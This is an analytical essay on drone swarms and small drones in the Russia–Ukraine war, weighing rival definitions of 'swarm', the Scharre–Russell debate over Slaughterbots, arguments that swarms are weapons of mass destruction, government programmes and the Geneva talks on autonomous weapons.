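# Drone swarms in public debate and small drones in actual war

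## Small drones, swarms and the claims to be tested

A drone is an aircraft with no crew aboard. A pilot may steer it from the ground, or software may fly it along a planned route. Armed forces have flown large, costly drones for decades, but drones became cheaper and more numerous after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's interview study from the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that Ukraine's forces alone used up more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. Most of these were small drones, light enough for a front-line team to launch. Small drones range from palm-sized quadcopters, which fly on four rotors, to fixed-wing aircraft weighing ten or twenty kilograms.

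Public discussion of small drones often turns to swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide or reassign tasks among themselves with limited human control. The drones over Ukraine mostly watch, locate people and vehicles, and hit targets one at a time with a pilot at the controls. Whether swarms deserve this attention depends on what counts as a swarm and on which of several claims about swarms a speaker is making.

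### The machines

The camera quadcopter is the kind of drone a civilian can buy in a shop. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market, and its Mavic series is so common in Ukraine that soldiers use "Mavic" for the whole type, as the journalist David Hambling explains in CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal from West Point. Infantry units use it to see beyond the next treeline and to tell artillery crews where their shells are landing. Some drone crews also drop small munitions from it.

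A fixed-wing reconnaissance drone looks like a large model aeroplane. Its wings keep it in the air longer than rotors would, so it can watch roads and gun positions well behind the front. The Ukrainian Shark-M and the Russian Orlan-10 are examples.

Bomber drones are large multi-rotor aircraft that drop several munitions one at a time, then return to reload. They work mostly at night because their size makes them easy to see and shoot by day. Crews use them to attack shelters and buildings, lay mines, and carry food, water and ammunition to positions that trucks can no longer reach.

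The FPV (first-person view) drone descends from the racing quadcopter. Its pilot wears goggles that show a live camera feed and usually flies the drone into the target, so most are used only once.

The one-way attack drone is a separate type, though news reports often conflate it with the others. The best-known model is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It has a seven-foot wingspan, flies a preset route to a distant target and explodes there. Russia launches these drones at Ukrainian cities by the hundred. In *Drone Swarms* (2026), published on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, Artem Veselov complains that people routinely call such raids swarms.

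Most of the figures below come from Hambling, Molloy and the KSE Institute (2025), a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics.

| Kind | Rough cost | How far it flies |
|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | under $2,500 for the newest Mavic (CTC Sentinel) | 8–10 km from the pilot (KSE Institute) |
| Fixed-wing reconnaissance drone | perhaps $10,000–50,000 (an inference, explained below) | 30–50 km out, with two to three hours in the air (KSE Institute) |
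| Bomber drone | about $20,000 (Molloy) | usually 15–20 km (KSE Institute); up to 40 km (Molloy) |
| FPV drone | under $500 in basic form (CTC Sentinel) | about 20 km (CTC Sentinel) |
| One-way attack drone (Shahed-136) | about $35,000 (CTC Sentinel) | more than 1,200 km in some cases (CTC Sentinel) |

These numbers need qualifying. The newest Mavic has an advertised range of more than 20 miles, several times what crews get from such drones at the front. One soldier told Molloy that an unmodified Mavic reaches 3 km there, and that better antennas and signal boosters extend this to 15 km out and 15 km back on a lucky day. Add-ons also quickly raise the basic FPV price. By Hambling's figures, a cheap thermal camera adds $250 or more, a fibre-optic cable in place of the radio at least $200, and software that can lock on to a target a few hundred dollars. Solid prices for fixed-wing reconnaissance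 drones are harder to find. The KSE Institute estimates that the interceptor drones Ukraine sends against them, with their supporting equipment, cost about a tenth as much as the aircraft they bring down. Molloy puts an interceptor at $1,000 to $5,000. Multiplying this by ten gives the range in the table, which is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### The link and the three jobs

A pilot sends steering commands to a small drone by radio, and the drone sends back video. An FPV pilot who loses the video cannot see where the drone is going, and a hill, a wall or distance alone can break the link. Many drones also use satellite navigation signals to work out where they are. An enemy can jam either kind of signal (drown it out) or spoof it (replace it with a false one). A fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone replaces the radio link, but it adds weight and snags on trees.

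The link can also expose the target and the crew. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could once watch an FPV drone's analogue video and see what it was about to hit. Digital links have made that much harder, but the ground station and its antennas still emit signals, so crews now place them away from the pilot.

Drones and the radio equipment around them do three broad jobs in this war. Surveillance and sensing means finding, identifying and following people, vehicles and signals by camera, radar, sound or radio receiver. Electronic attack means using radio energy to disrupt an enemy's links, navigation or sensors. The transmitter is usually on the ground or on a vehicle, and drones are more often the target of electronic attack than the source. Strike means hitting the target. A single Mavic may spot a trench and then drop a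 grenade into it, but more often one drone finds the target and another attacks it, with people passing the information between them. Stacie Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, calls this arrangement a stack. Several operators coordinate several drones through battle-management software or ordinary communications, and the drones do not coordinate with one another.

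### From salvo to swarm

The word "swarm" mixes three properties that vary separately: the number of drones, whether they coordinate in flight, and how much they decide without a person.

In a salvo, many drones take off together, each on its own preset route, and none of them responds to what the others do. Planners can also fix the times, so that drones on different routes turn or arrive together. Militarnyi places this synchronised plan between a salvo and a swarm, because it may look like a swarm from below while all the intelligence stays in the planning. Geir Dullerud, who directs an autonomy centre at the University of Illinois, refers to the same thing in AFCEA's *Swarms and Strategy*, which calls it a "blind ballet".

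Under group control, one operator directs several drones through software that handles their routes and spacing. The drones do coordinate in flight, but all of that coordination may run through the operator's station. If the station stops transmitting, the drones may have only their last instructions to follow.

Terminal guidance fits awkwardly on this ladder because it concerns a single drone. Software steers the drone through the last stretch to a target, usually one that a human has chosen. For example, a module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law lets an FPV pilot mark a target from several hundred metres away and then takes over the flying, though the pilot can still intervene. This gives the drone a little autonomy but no coordination with other drones. Even a fully autonomous drone, which finds, selects and attacks a target without a human decision at that moment, may operate without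 any others.

A drone swarm needs both coordination and autonomy, but it does not strictly need large numbers. Three drones that share sensor data and decide among themselves which attacks first are closer to a swarm than three hundred Shaheds are.

The steps differ in what would happen if defenders shot down ten drones out of a hundred. In a salvo, the other ninety carry on and the ten targets go unhit. The same happens with a synchronised plan, but the losses also leave gaps in the timing. Under group control, an operator has to notice the losses and send replacements. In a swarm, the surviving drones detect the losses and divide the ten targets among themselves.

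Drone light shows are a good test, since they are where most people have seen thousands of drones move as one. TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record* describes a display over the Chinese city of Liuyang in which 15,947 drones, each on a programmed flight path, drew towers and blossoms in the sky. The drones were following a synchronised plan worked out beforehand, and if one fails in such a show, the picture simply has a dark spot. The record has since gone to a show of 33,615 drones in Sichuan on 20 May 2026, which Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026) describes as "a single swarm" with distributed control. Those drones may have shared their positions to keep out of one another's way, which would be coordination of a sort, but they had no tasks to reassign.

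A hundred attack drones flying preset routes are a salvo. If they also share an arrival time, the salvo follows a synchronised plan. Terminal guidance would make each drone harder to stop by jamming, since it could finish the attack after losing its link, but it would not make the group any more of a swarm. The group becomes a swarm only when the drones pass information to one another and act on it.

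Dullerud imagines drones that cannot communicate by radio but use cameras to watch one another and adjust, much as insects do. Such a group would share information without sending messages, so it would probably still count as a swarm, and there would be no radio link between the drones to jam. Nobody in the AFCEA article claims that current formations can do this.

### Rival definitions

In Militarnyi in August 2026, Veselov defined a swarm as a group of autonomous systems performing a common mission with limited human control. His longer test requires the systems to share information, reassign tasks, adapt to losses, keep working through electronic warfare, and produce repeatable effects at the operational or strategic level. The first four requirements concern how a group works, but the fifth concerns what it achieves in a war, so a small group could meet the first four and fail the fifth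 only because of its size. Veselov partly concedes this when he says a Ukrainian system that coordinates a handful of drones has "elements of real swarm behavior". The fifth requirement is better read as a test of whether swarms matter yet.

A month earlier, Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argued in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" is the best description of current technology. He focuses on how many machines one person can direct. He recalls a 2007 study that predicted a ceiling of about five vehicles per operator, even with perfect autonomous systems, and says one person can now control a hundred drones.

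Tollast's phrase more accurately describes what armies can buy today, and it leaves room for modest improvements, such as drones in a salvo that turn back by themselves when they meet jamming. But it covers both group control and true swarms, so it doesn't mark the step from one to the other, which is what Veselov cares about. The two men barely differ on the facts, and neither thinks that swarms have operated at meaningful scale in Ukraine.

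Other definitions of a swarm are much stricter or much looser. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Emma Bates and Quick, 2025) requires a distributed system, in which the drones continuously agree on a shared picture of the situation and decide jointly, with no leader drone or central controller whose loss would break the group. This excludes light shows, drones that follow a leader, and one person flying a hundred drones. Bates and Quick write that they have seen no true swarm anywhere. Bates runs a start-up that sells distributed-systems software for national security, so the strict definition calls for the kind of product her company offers, though that does not make it wrong.

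*Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-linked body in Germany, proposes a loose definition of a swarm as any formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. It leaves autonomy and exact numbers to sub-terms such as "autonomous swarm". The centre wants a term that defenders can also use, and a soldier under attack cannot see whether the drones overhead are communicating with one another. But this definition excludes a drone light show only because the show has no military objective, and the article allows that people outside the military might drop that requirement.

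Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* draws the line differently, at the point where drones no longer need continuous steering and can identify targets alone. This definition covers autonomy but not coordination. The article's example is Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, which Tollast calls "swarm-like" and Veselov says was not a swarm.

### Three claims and a rival

With so many definitions about, the case for swarms is easier to test in three parts.

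The first claim is that swarms are already in use at scale. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opens by calling autonomously coordinating swarms "a battlefield staple in Ukraine". It then describes small squads of drones that coordinate which will attack first. Militarnyi accepts that such groups exist and puts their size at three, eight or at most twenty-five. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how common they are, which counts of missions could settle.

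The second claim is that swarms would be decisive. Bates and Quick make the boldest case, arguing that organised mass defeated the unstructured melee, manoeuvre then defeated mass, and the swarm will defeat manoeuvre. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. Blue flies in perfect formation under one operator, while Red's drones assess the scene together, assign one drone to each target and keep a common picture even when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Red comes out ahead because Bates and Quick assume it has everything that is hard to build, including short-range drone-to-drone links that survive the jamming. The argument may still be right, but its proponents hold that no true swarm exists, so the only possible evidence comes from models and trials rather than combat.

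These two claims are hard to support with the same definition of a swarm. Under the loose definition, swarms are plainly in use, but they include Russia's mass raids, which have not decided the war. Under the strict definition, swarms might well be decisive, but nobody is using them. A reader who finds both claims in one article should check whether it uses "swarm" in the same sense throughout.

The third claim is that swarms deserve attention and money first. Britain's Defence Investment Plan, which Tollast's commentary discusses, promises operational impact through "AI-enabled swarms", and Bates and Quick want American procurement to shift towards the software a swarm would need. The third claim does not follow from the second, because a weapon could be decisive in ten years and still be a poor first purchase for an army that lacks radios, trained pilots or ordinary quadcopters. Tollast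 is keen on multi-drone control but warns that a fixation on fully autonomous swarms misses near-term gains.

A rival claim is that the near-term effect of drones comes from surveillance, sensing and electronic attack. On surveillance, Pettyjohn argues that finding the enemy and guiding artillery has mattered more than drone strikes, and that the many videos of quadcopters dropping grenades mislead people about this. She drew mainly on published sources and on interviews with officials and experts, did no field research in Ukraine, and followed the war only to September 2023. On electronic attack, she makes the narrower claim that it is the most effective way to stop drones. That is a reason to take jamming seriously on both sides of the fight, but it doesn't show whether drones are more useful for jamming or in swarms.

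The rival claim and the swarm claims do not strictly contradict each other, because a swarm is a way of organising drones, and drones organised that way could do surveillance. But swarms and surveillance compete for budgets, training time and ministers' attention, so the useful comparison is between spending an extra sum on drones that coordinate and spending the same sum on better cameras, receivers, jammers and links.

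Both sides can overlook strikes by ordinary drones with human pilots. In discussions of swarms, the piloted FPV drone tends to appear as a stage that armies will soon leave behind. The rival claim took shape when artillery still did most of the damage and drones mainly spotted targets. That had changed by 2025, at least on Ukrainian figures. The KSE Institute reports that drones engaged 80–85% of front-line targets and identified 80–90% of targets in active combat zones. These shares do not show whether drones matter more for strike or for spotting, since most targets must be counted in both, and "engaged" does not mean destroyed. But they make it hard to regard piloted strike as a minor use of drones. Euromaidan Press' *FPV drones get all the attention* (2026) argues that the reusable heavy bomber drone is more dangerous to Russian troops than the FPV drone.

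## What has been claimed about drone swarms, and by whom

### The theorists

Military writers were arguing for swarms before anyone had the drones to form one. Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study for the American research institute RAND, were thinking mainly of soldiers. They describe swarming as a way of attacking in which small units, called pods and clusters, stay in touch through a network and strike a point from all directions in repeated pulses, some from close by and some from a distance. Such units would depend on a steady flow of information far more than a traditional army does. Arquilla and Ronfeldt consider protecting that flow a condition of success. The sequence that Bates and Quick use, from melee through mass and manoeuvre to swarm, goes back to this study.

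Swarming as a tactic is much older than drones. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study published by the US Air Force's Air University, Kallenborn (2020) gives the example of the Mongols, whose horse archers could converge on an enemy from many sides. He also distinguishes the tactic from drone swarms, since drones that share information and divide up tasks would still be a drone swarm if they flew in single file and hit one bridge.

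Drones entered the discussion gradually. Tollast recalls in RUSI's commentary that planners in the mid-2000s wanted them to protect convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers watching for roadside bombs were exposed to snipers. Researchers at MIT flew some early "swarms" in 2006. Each experiment took weeks to plan, and a computer on the ground did most of the processing.

Paul Scharre made the case for robot swarms as a weapon of major war. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons before joining the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Pettyjohn also works. Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, subtitled "The Coming Swarm", argued that cooperating autonomous robots would bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to a battle. The Nation (2024) quotes his prediction that they would outdo "today's networked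 forces" in all four. CNAS's *The Coming Swarm* (2014), his shorter version of the argument, credits single robots with the more modest advantages of longer range and more time in the field.

Scharre, the best-known early advocate of swarms, argued that they deserved early attention and money as well as that they would be decisive. Many of the technologies behind them would be available to everybody, so America could not expect to keep them to itself, and the advantage would go to whoever first learned how to use them. The case for acting early depends heavily on timing, and he has since been cautious about that. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a long-running podcast, that a shift to swarming warfare was likely "over the next several decades". He does not think that armies are already using swarms at scale. The drones over Ukraine, he said, were mostly under remote control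 and were not really cooperating, and ten thousand drones that each look for a target are very different from ten thousand that work together.

### *Slaughterbots* and the reply to it

Before they turned to swarms, campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons mostly feared mistakes, such as a machine shooting children who were playing with toy guns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the best-known scientist in the campaign, came to see that emphasis as "a strategic mistake" (Russell 2022). He had given part of the reason in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Software gets better at telling soldiers from children, so an objection based on its errors weakens every year, unlike one based on the number of weapons.

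The film *Slaughterbots*, which Russell initiated and the Future of Life Institute paid for, presented the argument about numbers to the public in less than eight minutes in November 2017. The head of an invented company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and kills a mannequin with a small explosive charge. The drone in this scene is entirely computer-generated. According to Kallenborn's summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the company head claims that $25 million worth of the drones could wipe out half a city. Swarms of them then murder politicians and activists.

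Crowder (2017) interviewed Russell for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon after the film's release. Russell said he had wanted a film because officials kept misunderstanding the worry. A senior American defence official had seriously assured him that there was no danger of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rebellious computer in the Terminator films. Russell instead feared people giving orders to obedient machines. A company like Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer. Russell argued that killing can grow in the same way once a machine decides whom to kill, and that the machine then becomes a weapon of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

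He also told Crowder that anyone making only a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who for now did the job better. He thought autonomy mattered at tens of thousands, because there could never be enough pilots for that many. This argument depends on large numbers and autonomy, but not on coordination. The drones in the film behave as a swarm, but the argument would be almost as strong if each one hunted alone.

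Scharre replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reprints his opening, which says the film works very well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions he found in the film: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece hostile to a ban, quotes the four assumptions in full. Russell answered with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes their answer at length.

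Russell's group pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone that flies into its target. It was already mass-produced and was designed for use against people. It still needed a radio link to an operator, but the Pentagon was funding research to reduce its reliance on that link, and the group expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous. They also cited the 2016 Perdix trial, in which American fighter jets released 103 tiny unarmed drones, and found it hard to see why anyone would want so many just for reconnaissance.

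That last inference is weak. Kallenborn, who shares much of Russell's worry, writes that designers have typically built swarms as sensor platforms that watch an area together. The forecast about numbers looks much better, given how quickly Ukraine's forces now use up drones. But most of those drones have pilots, and Ukraine uses them mainly against an army, so the Ukrainian case doesn't settle whether Scharre was right to doubt that governments would stockpile autonomous drones for killing civilians en masse.

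Scharre argued that governments were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Russell's group compared this confidence with British experience during the Blitz. Nobody had a better motive to find countermeasures than the British, they wrote, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties those countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective. The comparison is a fair warning about the first months of a new threat, but it is less useful for judging defences after several years of work.

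The Cipher Brief, an American national-security news site, reports that a microwave weapon called Leonidas brought down 49 quadcopters at once in an August 2025 test in Indiana. Pettyjohn told the site that microwave weapons were the one emerging technology that might knock out a true swarm, but that they have a short range, need a lot of energy and can damage friendly electronics. She did not think the United States was ready. If Russell's group meant that no defence would come, it was wrong, but it was right that a workable prototype can arrive long before wide protection does.

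Scharre and Russell were closer on terrorists' access to weapons than the tone of the exchange suggests. Scharre thought that nobody could keep crude autonomous drones from terrorists, any more than they could keep cars from them. Russell had already told Crowder that outsiders would find it easier and easier to make such weapons in small quantities. He was worried about mass-produced drones, which would probably cost less than an AK-47 and would not need a trained fighter for each one. His group cited an estimate that Islamic State's 2015 budget was $2 billion, probably enough for millions of weapons "if they were available on the black market".

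A treaty is meant to keep that condition from being met. Russell's model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are low-tech, but the convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly by requiring chemical companies to check who their customers are. Scharre doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work and thought it might make things worse. The main question is whether drones are more like chemical weapons or cars. Drones have many lawful buyers, and the software that makes them autonomous is easy to copy, so inspectors would have a harder job than they do with chemicals. But a buyer would struggle to give an innocent reason for ordering a hundred thousand armed drones.

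That left the question of whether terrorists could organise such an attack. Russell's group answered that autonomy takes the place of organisation. A state can send thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but a small group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons. They therefore argued that an arms race in such weapons would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to groups without comparable restraints. This is the most original part of the reply, but it assumes a good deal. Although software removes the need for pilots, someone still has to buy, hide and move the weapons and keep the plot secret, and large plots tend to fail at those tasks.

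In a response excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, and that such disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) noted that homemade drones, thirteen by his count, had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He expected non-state groups to carry out more attacks of this kind, on a larger scale, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate. He did not expect any such group to reach a scale at which "weapons of mass destruction" would be a reasonable description. Kallenborn counts ten drones in the Syrian attack and trusts neither Russia's claim to have defeated them nor a rebel movement's claim to have destroyed an air-defence launcher.

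The two men's positions had hardly changed a year later. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said he was not too worried about swarms of robot tanks, which would be an expensive way to kill a city's inhabitants. Small drones worried him because they were cheap, and he again named mass production as the remaining barrier. Scharre replied that as the threat grows, more people have a reason to invest in countermeasures.

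Neither Russell nor the film claims that swarms are in use. Russell's claim that large numbers of autonomous drones would be decisive is about massacres, not battles. He also wants them at the top of the agenda, but he is asking diplomats to prohibit them, whereas Scharre in 2014 was asking the Pentagon for a programme.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn asked whether Russell's phrase was accurate. He defines a drone swarm as several uncrewed craft that share an objective and change their behaviour by communicating with one another. If people coordinate the drones, either live or by programming them beforehand, he calls them "drones en masse" instead. He argues that the only swarms that belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are those that carry weapons and choose their own targets.

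The first of his two grounds is scale. He argues that practical limits cap what a conventional weapon can do, while a buyer with enough money and the right software can keep adding drones to a swarm until it passes any casualty threshold. His example is the chipmaker Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. If all of those carried bombs, he writes, they could certainly cause mass casualties. But Intel's drones were performing light shows, and if their routes were planned beforehand, as is usual in such shows, they count as drones en masse by his own definition. The example shows that one company can keep a great many drones in the air, but not whether a swarm of that size can share information under fire.

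Kallenborn's other argument is that such swarms cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He reasons that the more drones there are, the harder it is for people to direct them, so a very large swarm has to choose its own targets. To do this properly, it must distinguish a rifle from a rake, often behind branches or under camouflage, and recognise when a soldier is wounded. He suspects that this would take something near human intelligence. In the 2021 podcast he added that a swarm can make errors worse, because one drone that misidentifies a target may pass its mistake to ten thousand others.

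The argument about scale may prove too much, since any cheap weapon becomes a means of mass killing in large enough numbers. Russell replies in Breaking Defense that one person cannot aim and fire thousands of rifles. The argument about discrimination may stop applying if the machines learn to discriminate, which would leave only the argument about scale. Russell himself expects software to make fewer targeting mistakes as it improves, and Kallenborn concedes that warships on the open sea are easier to identify than people on land.

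Kallenborn gives legal reasons why the label "weapons of mass destruction" matters, among them that the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict such weapons without defining them. He also cites a 2012 Washington Post poll on Syria, in which only 17 per cent of Americans wanted their country to get involved militarily, but 63 per cent said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. A label that can change opinion this much can also be abused. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* acknowledges critics' view that the term made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as bad as nuclear ones, which frightened the public and policymakers more than the facts warranted. The article still defends the term, on the ground that what it covers affects decisions about buying, deploying and using weapons.

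Kallenborn is much less enthusiastic about swarms as a deterrent. There are many possible defences against drones, so a government cannot be sure of carrying out a threat to use a swarm, and he expects nuclear weapons to remain more reliable. He also notes that better swarms will probably cost more, which would reduce the price advantage that makes them attractive.

By 2026 some writers were arguing that drone swarms could cause mass destruction without any new technology. They reason that software struggles on the battlefield because it has to pick out particular military targets from everything else. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random does not have that problem, so the threat may arrive before good autonomous weapons do. Critics have answered that such an attacker already has simpler and cheaper means, that a large programme needs the resources of a state or something close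 to one, and that secret plots tend to leak as they grow. A third group thinks the most likely owners are weak states that want a deterrent and could never build a nuclear weapon. This conflicts with Kallenborn's doubts about deterrence. The dispute depends on how well cities could defend themselves, which has not been tested.

Kallenborn and these later writers claim that masses of armed autonomous drones would be decisive against civilians. Kallenborn also wants export controls, treaties and better verification now. He admits that verification would be hard, because full autonomy exists mainly in code.

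### What governments have announced

Governments mostly talk about swarms as future capabilities. The table compares their announced aims with what the sources report as built, shown or used. The American, Swedish, Chinese and Ukrainian entries cover late 2025, and the British ones cover 2026.

| Country | Announced aim | Built, shown or used |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of craft; possibly 1,000 armed drones in a swarm by 2027 (The Cipher Brief) | Prototype contracts and tests |
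| Britain | "Operational impact through AI-enabled swarms" (RUSI) | Several hundred trained tactical drone operators; live-fire trials of one operator directing several craft, not all of them British |
| Sweden | Soldiers who each control 100 drones (The Cipher Brief) | A programme that the armed forces unveiled in January 2025 |
| China | A crewless carrier aircraft that releases up to 100 small drones (The Cipher Brief) | The aircraft itself, at an air show in November 2024 |
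| Ukraine | Large autonomous swarms | Groups of three to eight drones, in more than 100 uses (The Cipher Brief) |

The American effort in late 2025 ran largely through Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to get new systems to the forces faster, which included several swarm projects. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write prototype software for coordinating many craft. The figure of 1,000 armed drones comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and describes what the United States could deploy. The Pentagon has since turned to organisation, planning a command that could buy equipment and write doctrine but would not in itself put a swarm in the field. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo of 30 November called for this Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the department's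 drone efforts, to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Britain's present force seems small compared with what it has promised. Tollast estimates that less than half a per cent of the British Army are trained tactical drone operators. He blames a reluctance to buy drones that may soon be out of date, though he thinks software updates have made this less of a worry. The government has also funded research on swarms that combine land, sea and air craft. The plan presents swarms as an early spending priority, and Tollast supports the spending.

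Chinese displays are the hardest to interpret. The Jiu Tian carrier aircraft weighs 11 tons and reportedly has a range of more than 4,000 miles, so it could take short-range drones a very long way. But a carrier can release a hundred drones that don't communicate with each other, and an air show doesn't reveal whether its drones do. In a 2022 research flight, drones steered themselves through a bamboo forest in China, which is a real achievement in navigation, but nobody was shooting at them or jamming them. Tollast points out that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan are sometimes based on light shows.

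China's strength in manufacturing is better established. The Cipher Brief puts China's share of the world's commercial drones at about 70 per cent. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, thinks China could make tens of millions of military drones, compared with the millions that Russia and Ukraine make, and asks whether the United States could defend a carrier group against 10,000 of them. This is a serious question about salvos even if the drones don't operate as a swarm, though a swarm might make the problem worse.

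Claims about Russia and Iran come mostly from outsiders. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security, says, much as Veselov does, that Russia's mass raids are not true swarms. He expects Russia to achieve true swarming eventually, and describes an Iranian programme called "Mass Flight" that aims to make Shahed drones swarm using off-the-shelf parts. Jackson is also one of the few speakers who imagine a swarm doing something other than strike. In his scenario, Russian drones loiter over the Baltic Sea and disrupt radio signals and computer networks on shore. He calls this more than a nuisance, but thinks it would probably not lead NATO to invoke Article 5, its collective-defence clause.

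The claim that swarms are already in use comes more often from journalists and vendors than from ministries. The Cipher Brief opens with drones that share information on enemy positions and fight with no humans involved, and says that swarms are already operational in at least one case, the Ukrainian groups in the table. Later in the piece, Bendett says that the components exist but that "none of it has really come together yet". Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral who led US naval intelligence, says true swarms in complex fighting are probably "a bridge too far today". Serhii Kupriienko, whose company Swarmer makes the software behind the Ukrainian groups, calls swarming "the current big thing". He has a product to sell, but he is also one of the few people in the debate whose product soldiers have used.

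### Forecasts with dates

The most quoted date, 2027, comes from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a 2025 article, reports his prediction that by then "human involvement will be fully or partially removed" from controlling weapons and deciding what to attack. Although the headline is about a race for swarms, his prediction is about autonomy and would come true even if every drone fought alone.

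"Fully or partially" is also a broad phrase. When the article appeared, software was already flying some drones through the last stretch to a target, which could generously be called partial removal. Full removal looked distant. A pilot called Bohdan, whose unit had tested automatic targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was raw and did badly against moving vehicles. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, expected real combat robots within the next decade. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, thought AI's direct effect on the battlefield would stay minimal for Ukraine in this war. In mid-2026, months before Zaluzhnyi's date, Tollast still found no use of swarms on a meaningful scale.

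Other forecasts are harder to check. Russell guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce weapons like those in his film in less than two years, an estimate that depends on effort and sets no date. In the 2021 podcast he recalled a Russian ambassador telling the talks in Geneva that autonomous weapons were 20 or 30 years away and that discussing them was a waste of time. Russell replied by naming products already on sale, including the Turkish Kargu, whose maker advertised autonomous attack and which later featured in headlines about Libya. Both the ambassador and the campaigners had a stake in their dates, because a treaty seems more urgent when the weapons are close.

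### The rules under discussion in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members need near-consensus to act, so a few reluctant states can slow the rest. Campaigners showed the film *Slaughterbots* to delegates there in 2017, and the meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking. France and Germany sought support at the time for a political declaration on human control of lethal attacks but, by Russell's account, won little.

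On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The talks concern autonomy, so their effect on swarms depends on the definition the experts agree on. Russell favours one that covers weapons able to locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. Under that definition, the rules would cover a single drone that hunts people by itself, but not a swarm that only gathers information or a hundred drones whose operator approves every target. Russell told Crowder in December 2017 that the odds of a ban within ten years were worse than even. The experts' two years end in late 2028.

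## Why swarms get more attention than ordinary drones

### How large the gap is

Complaints that swarms get too much attention rest mostly on impressions. Veselov, writing for Militarnyi, lists "swarm" among the most overused words of the war but doesn't count its uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) make the broader complaint that most public and academic debate about military AI has centred on weapons that kill without human control, an edge case among the technology's military uses. They offer this as background to a survey and did not measure it.

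The studies that counted press coverage counted related topics. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned artificial intelligence. It then searched those for phrases that signalled one of four storylines, including "Killer Robots", in which machines choose and attack targets without supervision. The search terms for this storyline ranged from "slaughterbots" and "laws of war" to words as general as "autonomy", so the count is generous, though it misses any article about drones that never mentioned AI. Even so, it found only 480 killer-robot articles, against 1,702 that presented AI as a race between rivals. In 2020 the killer-robot story appeared in 0.2 per cent of articles about AI, the smallest share of the four.

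These figures are evidence against the view that the press was obsessed with autonomous weapons. But they end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they do not separate swarms from other autonomous weapons.

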